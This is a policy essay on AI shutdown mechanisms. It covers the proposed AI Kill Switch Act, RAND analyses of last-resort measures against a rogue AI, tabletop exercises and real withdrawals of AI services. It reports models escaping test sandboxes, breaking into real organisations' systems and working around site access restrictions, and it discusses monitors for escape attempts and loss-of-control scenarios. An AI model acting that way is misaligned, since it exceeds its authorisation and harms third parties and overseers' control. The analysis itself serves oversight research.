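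Anyone ordering a shutdown would first have to find out where the incident was coming from and which intervention would stop it with the least disruption. They would also need to know who controlled that intervention, how to reach them and how to check that it had worked. In the white paper's example of a mid-sized firm, these questions are easy to answer once investigators have traced the intrusions to the firm's servers. Tracing them is hard because the victims are a few hundred separate organisations and the firm has noticed nothing wrong.

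Unlike people responding to an AI incident, refinery engineers know in advance which valve to close and who can close it. A law that created a single AI kill switch would have to specify one level and one kind of owner, so it would not cover incidents that required a different level or owner.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the companies that offer the largest models to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July, days after the news of OpenAI's agents. No existing law guarantees that companies have this ability, according to Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted in Roll Call's *AI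 companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these actions. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
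- the system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, which kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only one of the four requires deaths or large losses, so the Secretary could in principle act before an incident did much damage. A credible risk of an incident isn't enough for an order, though the Secretary could require companies to be able to respond to such a risk with milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an older version.

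The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. Officials then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other technical evidence. The company could restart the model later because it keeps the weights, but the bill sets no time limit on an order.

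Appeals wouldn't delay a shutdown. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

Reporting could be much slower, because a company would have up to 15 days after learning of a covered incident to tell the Secretary. The order could therefore come two weeks late unless the company reported sooner or officials learned of the incident another way.

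### Who would have to obey

The bill covers AI systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power. A company falls under it only if it runs such a system, or a product that includes one, as a service for others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The following results come from applying these definitions to several kinds of incident.

| Where the system runs | Who could stop it | Would the order reach them? |
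|---|---|---|
| A large developer's own service | the developer | yes |
| A cloud company's service that offers another developer's model | the cloud company | yes, if it earns enough from such models |
| Servers rented by the mid-sized firm in the white paper's example | the firm or its landlord | probably not |
| A private person's computer, using a downloaded model | that person | no |
| A hidden server, using stolen weights | the thieves or the building's owner | no |

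In the white paper's example, the Secretary could send an order to the model's developer, who is probably large enough to be covered but can't carry it out. The Secretary would update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year and might extend them to smaller firms. But the bill exempts anyone who offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, and its powers over companies don't cover their landlords or utilities.

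Lieu argued in August that Congress should pass the bill this year because closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill fits such models best because their developers can usually reach every copy.

Even there, the wording leaves it unclear whether the Hugging Face incident would be covered. A covered incident has to happen outside structured testing, and OpenAI said that this one occurred during an internal evaluation. The bill defines red-teaming, a common form of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, so an agent that leaves that environment is arguably no longer being tested. A company resisting an order might argue that the test was still under way.

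The penalty for disobeying an order is up to $20 million a day. A company with the minimum $500 million in annual revenue from AI earns about $1.4 million a day from it, so the maximum fine would be nearly 15 times that. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the maximum would be about 15% of daily revenue, which an owner who expected to win a race with competitors might decide to pay. The government would also have to give notice and the opportunity for a hearing before imposing the fine.

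To force a company to obey sooner, the Secretary could ask the Attorney General to sue. That would put the matter back in court, where a judge would at least have a statute to apply. The bill would make a shutdown much faster if the company obeyed the law, and somewhat faster if it didn't.

*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, opens with the kind of story it says inspired the bill, in which a rogue AI has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. In that story, a switch that worked through the same servers would probably fail, and somebody would have to go to the building to shut them down. But the story doesn't show that a switch would cause a disaster, as the headline claims. The confrontation model described earlier offers an argument for that claim, but it applies only to switches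 that might fail.

### The Senate, California and the United Kingdom

Feldgoise and colleagues list Lieu and Moran's U.S. House bill, H.R. 9917, alongside a Senate bill, S. 5417, and legislation from Representative Kean as recent proposals to require kill switches. They add that some of the proposals they list would also let government officials order the switches' use. In mid-November 2026 these were still proposals, so the Secretary of Homeland Security could not yet give the order that H.R. 9917 describes.

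California has taken a different approach. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order to accelerate independent oversight and, in the words of its title, "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". Creating a switch is an earlier step than giving anyone the power to use it. A governor's executive order mainly directs state agencies, so forcing a private company to shut down its model would ordinarily also require a law.

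In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to the Cybersecurity and Resilience Bill in May. Computer Weekly reports that it would have let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency. This is the broadest of these powers because it would have applied to the building regardless of who developed the model or how much they earned. The campaign group Control AI supported the amendment, arguing that a country unable to shut down a threatening model isn't truly sovereign over AI, but the government refused to take the power.

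### Deciding to stop and actually stopping

Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. This criticism is only partly true of H.R. 9917, because its requirements to maintain a working switch, confirm its use and submit to inspection all concern carrying out a decision. But these requirements apply only while the company still controls the model, and the white paper's power-cut scenario begins after the company has lost control.

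The bill doesn't say how officials would find a model running in someone else's data centre, who would contact the centre's owner, or how to deal with the backup generators. A broader power wouldn't necessarily solve these problems. Even if a British minister could legally turn off a data centre, somebody would still have to identify the right one, persuade its staff that the order was genuine, and switch off the generators without endangering any hospital whose records were on the same servers.

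Much of this work doesn't need a new law. Officials could draw up a list of data centres and people to call, and companies could rehearse a shutdown with their local utility. A list wouldn't give anyone the legal authority to order a shutdown, but it would save hours once somebody had that authority.

### Three last resorts

If copies of a dangerous AI spread around the world, even a perfect American law would reach only some of them. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who called a global cutoff almost impossible, examined three extreme measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). They were an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and specialised AI programs, which the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. He assumed a catastrophic and imminent threat from an AI that could function without human maintainers, which no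 present system can do. He left out power cuts at particular data centres because he was looking for measures with global reach.

A nuclear weapon exploded at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a conductor one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field to a tenth, and so the 500 volts to 50. Many modern devices also have some protection against voltage surges, and data centres may be better shielded than ordinary buildings. Vermeer concludes that nobody could know the real effect without trying it.

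One nuclear explosion produces a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The pulses would probably do great damage to power grids and communications, which people would need to fight any AI that survived. Other nuclear powers would also have trouble telling the attack from the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer thinks a global pulse is very unlikely to meet all the conditions for success. He points out that cutting the power to a known cluster of data centres would do less harm than attacking it with a pulse.

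**Internet shutdown.** Cutting global communications could stop an AI from spreading further and keep its copies from coordinating. It would also disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and the control systems of factories and utilities. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

- *Stopping traffic between networks.* The largest network companies direct much of the world's internet traffic and could make most of it unreachable if they all stopped at once. Most of them are probably outside the United States, however, and monitoring systems would detect the disruption and might reverse it automatically.
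- *Shutting down the domain name system.* This system translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations operate its 13 central servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer considers this perhaps the most manageable approach. But many computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and a capable AI might not need the names.
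- *Disconnecting cables and exchanges.* More than 1,000 exchanges connect networks to one another, and companies have built or planned over 600 undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still carry some.

All three would contain an AI without removing it from any computer, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet. If the AI still depended on people, containment might be more useful than Vermeer's assumption allows, because the AI's isolated sites would eventually need fuel and repairs. But fuel suppliers and repair companies use the internet too, so the shutdown would have to disrupt the AI's operations sooner than it hurt the people trying to outlast the AI.

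**Specialised AI.** People might release simpler AI programs to fight the dangerous one. Some, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy themselves and use up the computing power it needed. Others would search for the AI and delete it. This would be more selective than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but the programs are speculative. They might not beat a sophisticated opponent, and people could lose control of them too.

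Vermeer describes his analysis as preliminary, and the three options he examines are not the only possible ones. He allows that some of them could help in the right circumstances, but he finds none reliable. He recommends preparing with other countries before a crisis and, above all, preventing an AI from spreading worldwide. His doubts also make earlier action more important, because an official who waits for certainty before closing one data centre may later be left with only measures that could disable a continent.

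### Robot Insurgency

RAND has also tested how people might make such choices. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. Participants played the leading members of the US National Security Council and had two hours to advise the president on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future.

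In the first round, they learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of power and water supplies. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which had spread worldwide and begun taking over factories. The agents' motives were unknown.

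RAND's table lists 50 participants: seven current or former senior government leaders, 10 current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth run was the only one in which every participant had government experience. The exercise is therefore better evidence of which questions well-informed people would ask than of what a real president's advisers would decide. The researchers also made small changes to the scenario between runs and took the main findings from notes of the discussions.

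The most important question was who had attacked. Participants who suspected China regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If the attackers were terrorists, participants wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so acting on a wrong guess could have undermined the right response.

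Participants looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a data centre is close to shutting it down, so it is encouraging that participants were willing to consider it before they knew who the attacker was. They also became more willing to accept disruptive measures when they feared further attacks.

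A legal power to order a shutdown might not have helped them in the first week. H.R. 9917 would have required the Secretary of Homeland Security to determine that a covered AI system was involved, and nobody knew whether one was. The attack might have met the bill's threshold of 10 deaths, but the Secretary could not have determined from the deaths alone which company should receive the order.

In every run, participants doubted whether the United States could shut down vehicles, robots and control systems on a large scale. They wanted to switch off only the riskiest ones, but didn't know which those were. They also had no good list of infrastructure to disconnect for its own protection, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is far too broad for deciding quickly what to disconnect. They couldn't tell how much their emergency measures would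 harm the economy.

Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once AI agents had spread so widely. Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted faster technical analysis, stronger infrastructure and a detailed plan before any crisis began. Much of the necessary expertise was in AI companies, and the government would have needed network owners to tell it what the agents were doing. The scenario stipulated that the agents had spread by the second round, so these doubts are better evidence about a late response than about an early one.

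Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on later exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In their scenario, criminals used a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The model had a known developer, so it was much easier to decide whom to call about a shutdown than in Robot Insurgency. But the government had also backed the model, so ministers who wanted to shut it down would have had to give up a project they had supported.

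## Observed cases: AI services that were withdrawn or restricted

Real decisions to stop an AI service have been less dramatic than those in the exercises, but they had consequences for the people who made them. Between August 2025 and November 2026, companies and governments withdrew or restricted several AI services, some of which were back within weeks.

### A model its users wanted back

In August 2025 OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5, and removed the older GPT-4o from its chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't need anyone else's agreement to do this, but users objected so strongly that it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move creative and other work to a new model, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational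 style.

These users still had a tool that could do the work, since GPT-5 was the more capable model. But some had grown attached to GPT-4o, which was known for its people-pleasing manner. That manner led users to defend it, though GPT-4o did nothing to keep itself in service. MIRI's essay predicted that a disruptive shutdown would provoke organised opposition. In this case, OpenAI backed down over a much smaller inconvenience.

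OpenAI tried again six months later. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not bring the model back. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on any given day, but the share was bound to be small because only subscribers had regained access. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

Even then, OpenAI didn't switch the model off. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the retired models remain available through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to them. The slow approach probably made the second removal easier, since most users had moved on, but it took half a year, which would be too long in an emergency.

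### An order to every federal agency

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Department of Defense asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes in detail what followed.

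On 24 February 2026 the department's head, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

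Many civilian agencies obeyed within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of that week. The Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to identify what depended on Claude and what could replace it. Much of Claude's work was easy to interrupt. FedScoop lists analytical reports at the Department of Commerce, a coding pilot at the Idaho National Laboratory and document summaries for Customs and Border Protection.

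The armed forces took longer because, as PBS reported, they had already embedded Claude in military platforms. A memorandum of 5 March gave the department's branches 180 days, until 1 September, to remove it, even though the department had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth's order also required Anthropic to keep serving the department during the phase-out.

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and the court suspended the measures on 26 March, 27 days after the president's order. With the ban no longer in force, the National Security Agency, which is part of Hegseth's department, began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news reports in April.

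The final ruling came on 27 August, the day the president's six months would have ended. The court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. The ruling permanently bars the government from enforcing the restrictions, according to Pease in *Anthropic Court Ruling Alters Public Sector AI Procurement*. The government had appealed against the March decision, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until another court decided a related case.

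The ruling wouldn't necessarily protect a company in a real emergency. The court left the department free to choose another supplier, and it objected to the lack of a hearing partly because the government hadn't shown urgency. Officials facing an AI system that was doing harm would have a much better case for acting before a hearing.

The department had also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of military operations. In the lawsuit, Anthropic presented evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. Its limits on military use are contractual, and it has no technical means of enforcing them.

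Developers who keep their weights private can usually stop every copy of a model, but in this case only the department and its contractors can. Other armed forces will probably want the same arrangement, because they would see a supplier's ability to shut off their AI as a weakness.

At the February meeting, Hegseth had also warned that the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. A developer that tried to withdraw a dangerous model from a government that relied on it might face the same threat.

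Much of the burden fell on companies. Anthropic feared that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and over a hundred corporate customers contacted it with concerns. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations for government contractors complained of terminated contracts and disrupted workflows.

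### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government went further and restricted a model in public use. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, announced that it was disabling both models for everyone.

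The directive relied on export controls, which quickly had the same effect as a shutdown order under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. Americans lost access too, although the directive didn't name them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry, but it obeyed the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

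Fable was unavailable for 19 days. On 26 June the government let Mythos return for a limited group, which Fortune (2026) describes as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The shutdown was brief but gave officials leverage, and the company promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power for joint research.

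Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so the government was willing to inconvenience many users. But the model had been public for only three days, which gave people little time to come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models kept running.

The shutdown also did little to remove the ability that worried officials. Anthropic tested weaker models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that several could identify them too. These included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which an order to one company couldn't affect.

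According to DW, the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Such limits control who can use a model, but they don't prevent accidents while the developer is testing it.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.6. It appears to have been trying to complete its assigned test, with no separate goal, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

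OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. It found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured. In one case, a model couldn't reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. During part of that test, the model recognised that it was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise and stopped its attack without human intervention.

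The first search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found only in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later, much wider search of about 481 million records, which found nothing else as serious. An off-switch would not have helped in January, because nobody knew about the case then.

After the July discoveries, Anthropic paused outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. By the end of August the tests and most of the training had resumed, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A new monitor now checks test runs for escape attempts. When it detects one, it blocks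 the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

This monitor is a small automatic off-switch. It is fast enough to prevent harm, but it covers only systems running inside Anthropic's own tests, and it works only if it detects the escape attempt.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and had worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and these cases far less severe than the earlier ones. It still cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

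Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission for this pause, and its customers lost nothing. The pause did limit its own researchers, who can learn less about how a model behaves on the open internet if they test it offline. Most of the summer's pauses ended once new safeguards were in place, and this one may too.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the two companies were delaying some training and releases but that neither was stopping. Anthropic has called for a verifiable way for the industry to slow down together, which would reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing.

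### Driverless cars on the freeway

Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, suspended its freeway rides on 11 November 2026 after the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways that day, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). On 5 November three of its cars had driven into a construction zone on a Californian freeway, and the next day another had tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were controlling traffic.

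Waymo also voluntarily stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's ban didn't apply. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) says in its text that the extension was voluntary, although its headline suggests the state required it. Freeway rides had been available in only five of Waymo's 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Rides on city streets continued.

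The DMV could act five days after the second incident because Waymo needs a state permit to run driverless cars. Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department added a restriction to that permit. Officials didn't have to prove their case in court first or wait for somebody to be hurt. Waymo said the incidents in the construction zone involved no injuries or collisions. In the United States, companies that run chatbots or AI agents need no comparable permit that officials could restrict.

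This was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in California. Similar incidents on 18 May had led to an earlier restriction and corrective measures, but cars drove into construction zones again after the service resumed. Stopping the cars was easy both times, but judging when they were safe enough to return was harder. The new ban will stay in force until Waymo convinces the DMV that it has fixed the problems.

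### Who had to act, and who paid

| Case | Who had to act | Substitute | Who bore much of the cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | users attached to the old model | reversed for subscribers |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI | newer models | the remaining users | held in ChatGPT, but the API continued |
| Claude in government | over a dozen agencies, and contractors | other companies' models | Anthropic and contractors | suspended by a court after 27 days |
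| Fable 5 | Anthropic and three cloud companies | other Claude models, competitors' models | customers and Anthropic | restored after 19 days |
| Anthropic's web access in tests | Anthropic | offline tests | its researchers | announced in October 2026 |
| Waymo on freeways | Waymo | city streets, human drivers | riders and Waymo | in force until Waymo satisfies the DMV |

Decisions took effect faster when fewer organizations had to carry them out. When one company ran the service, a decision could take effect the same day. The federal ban required each agency to find its own uses of Claude, and contractors had to work out whether the ban covered products they had built with it. Fable 5 fell between these cases because customers could also reach it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic could promise only to restore access on those platforms as quickly as possible.

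All the users had a substitute, so none of these cases tests whether anyone would switch off a service with no replacement. The closest is the military's use of Claude, where other companies were ready to supply models but the department still wanted six months to change over. The GPT-4o case also shows that an equally capable replacement may not satisfy people who liked the original for reasons other than its capability.

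People also seem to find it easier to stop a service when others bear the burden. The Commerce Department and the California DMV placed most of the burden on companies and their customers, and the companies complied within a day. OpenAI risked losing subscribers and reversed its decision. Anthropic bore the burden of its pauses but kept them narrow. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since the systems also differed in how dangerous they seemed.

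No AI system in these cases resisted being switched off. The models that got out of their test environments were trying to finish a test, not hiding copies of themselves because they expected a shutdown. No one had to cut off electricity, chips or repairs. The operators changed settings, blocked accounts or obeyed a permit, and the data centres could go on running other models. These cases therefore provide evidence about software switches and the people who control them, but almost none about whether withholding supplies would work.

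The operators also cooperated, even when they disagreed. Anthropic disabled Fable within hours of receiving an order that it publicly called a misunderstanding. If Anthropic had refused, officials would have had to enforce the order in court or find another way into the data centres, including those of three other companies.

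## Economic and political data: the cost of switching off

The AI services that companies and governments withdrew in 2025 and 2026 all had substitutes, so their users could manage without them. Several writers argue that this will change as people rely more on AI, and that nobody may be willing to use an off-switch even if it works. In this situation, called lock-in, users keep a system they would rather be rid of because stopping it would be too disruptive.

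### From Butler to the production web

Butler made this argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863. He accepted that machines depended entirely on people to build, feed and repair them, but this did not reassure him, because people would do the work willingly, as their "business and interest". He urged readers to destroy every machine immediately, and said that if they found this impossible, it would prove that "the mischief is already done".

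Butler's test is too strict. A country that can't give up all its machines may still be able to give up a dangerous one, just as a Victorian factory owner could shut down a faulty boiler without abandoning steam. The lock-in argument is incomplete without a reason why people couldn't stop the particular systems that threatened them.

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, offers one in a story about competition between companies:

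1. Companies buy software that makes managers' decisions for them. Those that don't automate fall behind.
2. Highly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another. They form a "production web" that can operate without companies outside it.
3. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the staff at most of these companies. The workers receive generous retirement packages.
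4. Governments demand reports on what the companies are doing. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then follow or lose importance.
5. Some people ask officials to shut the web down. Officials find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, so the web keeps running.

Courts don't help either, because they judge competition cases by harm to consumers, and the web of companies sells consumers plenty of cheap goods. By the time everyone agrees that the companies threaten human survival, their facilities are well defended and people can't meet their basic needs without the companies.

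No AI system in the story has to plan any of this. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one person, the others keep walking and that person catches up. Shutting down one company would likewise leave its competitors doing the same thing, so Critch also wants to reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

This is a story, and Critch assumes the civil war without showing that it would happen. The second and third steps also require robots far better than today's. But the last two steps require only that people can't manage without AI. If Lee's forecast is right, that could happen decades before AI can survive without people.

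### How opponents lose their influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains in more detail how stopping AI could become harder. It starts from the claim that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and they spend much of it on what they want.

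Competition weakens this arrangement, as in Critch's story. Payroll taxes and safety rules also weaken it, because they apply to human workers but have few equivalents for AI.

Students and employers stop paying for skills that they expect AI to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. This can begin before AI is good enough to do the job. Suppose careers in a profession last 30 years and its members are evenly spread in age. If the profession stops training newcomers, within ten years it loses a third of the people who could take over if somebody switched the AI off.

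Meanwhile, people who want to stop AI lose leverage. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and a government has to listen to taxpayers partly because it needs their money. Soldiers and police can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI companies to one that relies on oil revenue and can ignore its citizens.

Attempts to protect people who lose their jobs can make AI harder to shut down. If a government taxes AI companies and pays the money to those people, they depend on the government, which in turn depends on the companies. Shutting down the AI would then also stop the payments.

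Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may be better placed to organise because many of them are highly skilled.

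This is a good objection to any story in which the public does nothing, but a weaker reason to expect a shutdown. Jedlička concedes that current protests are too small to halt AI's spread, and expects an opposing bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and businesses depend on AI. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers who resist while employers still need them have a much better chance of succeeding than those who wait.

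### When stopping is worth it

A decision-maker will stop a system only if the harm they expect to avoid is greater than the cost they expect to bear:

p × r × H > C

Here p is the chance that the system will cause a disaster if it keeps running, H is the size of the disaster, r is the share of the harm that a shutdown would prevent, and C is the loss to whoever decides on the shutdown, which can include money, votes or military strength.

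In the following invented example, a government considers on two different dates whether to switch off a system for a month. By the second date, the danger has doubled, but people also rely on the system much more.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster, p | 2% | 4% |
| Size of disaster, H | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| Share a shutdown would prevent, r | 80% | 80% |
| Expected harm avoided | $8 billion | $16 billion |
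| Cost of the shutdown, C | $5 billion | $25 billion |
| Chance of disaster needed to justify it | 1.25% | 6.25% |

If the government knows the true danger, it stops the system at the early date and leaves it running at the later one. But it has to rely on advisers. Suppose they are equally likely to estimate half the true danger, the true danger or twice the true danger. At the early date their estimate is 1%, 2% or 4%, and two of the three are high enough to justify a shutdown. At the later date it is 2%, 4% or 8%, and only 8% is high enough. The danger has doubled, but the chance that the government acts has fallen from two in three to one in three.

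Leaving the system on at the later date is sensible by the government's own calculations. If the government made a mistake, it was letting the cost of switching the system off grow so much faster than the danger.

The result also depends on the size of the disaster. If H were a hundred times larger, a 0.06% chance would justify the later shutdown, and all three estimates would be far above that. Lock-in therefore poorly explains why leaders would keep running a system they believed might kill everyone. It better explains inaction when the disaster is smaller, or when leaders think the warning is almost certainly wrong.

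The decision also depends on who makes it. Suppose that at the early date the system's developer would bear $1 billion of the shutdown's cost but only 5% of the disaster's. Shutting down would cost the developer $1 billion and spare it an expected $0.4 billion in harm, so it would keep the system running even though society as a whole would gain from stopping it.

### How much people relied on AI in late 2026

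Surveys suggest that many people use AI at work but few use it every day. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily. About 70% of those who used it at all could therefore go a day without noticing an outage.

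Companies also don't seem to earn much from AI yet. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that only 37% reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. If most firms see no effect on their profits, most could probably survive a month without AI.

These figures measure use, which is only a rough guide to dependence. Someone who drafts emails with AI every day would lose a little time without it, while a dispatcher who used it once a week, during the worst emergencies, might lose much more. Employees may also not realise that software they use contains an AI model.

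The important question for an off-switch is whether people would miss the AI within hours. For most office work they wouldn't, because staff can postpone it or do it more slowly. They would miss a system that makes decisions minute by minute if nobody is ready to take over. A driverless taxi on the road is one example, although it can pull over and a human driver can collect the passengers.

Weather forecasting falls between the two. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 (AFP, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). Google DeepMind's model predicts three days ahead about as well as earlier models predicted two days ahead. Few people would notice if it were switched off in a week without storms. During a hurricane, forecasters could fall back on other models, but coastal towns might lose about a day of reliable warning.

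The armed forces are harder to judge from outside. They had 180 days to replace Claude, which suggests that replacing it in a week would have been disruptive. But large organisations are slow to replace almost any software, so this isn't evidence that operations would have failed within hours.

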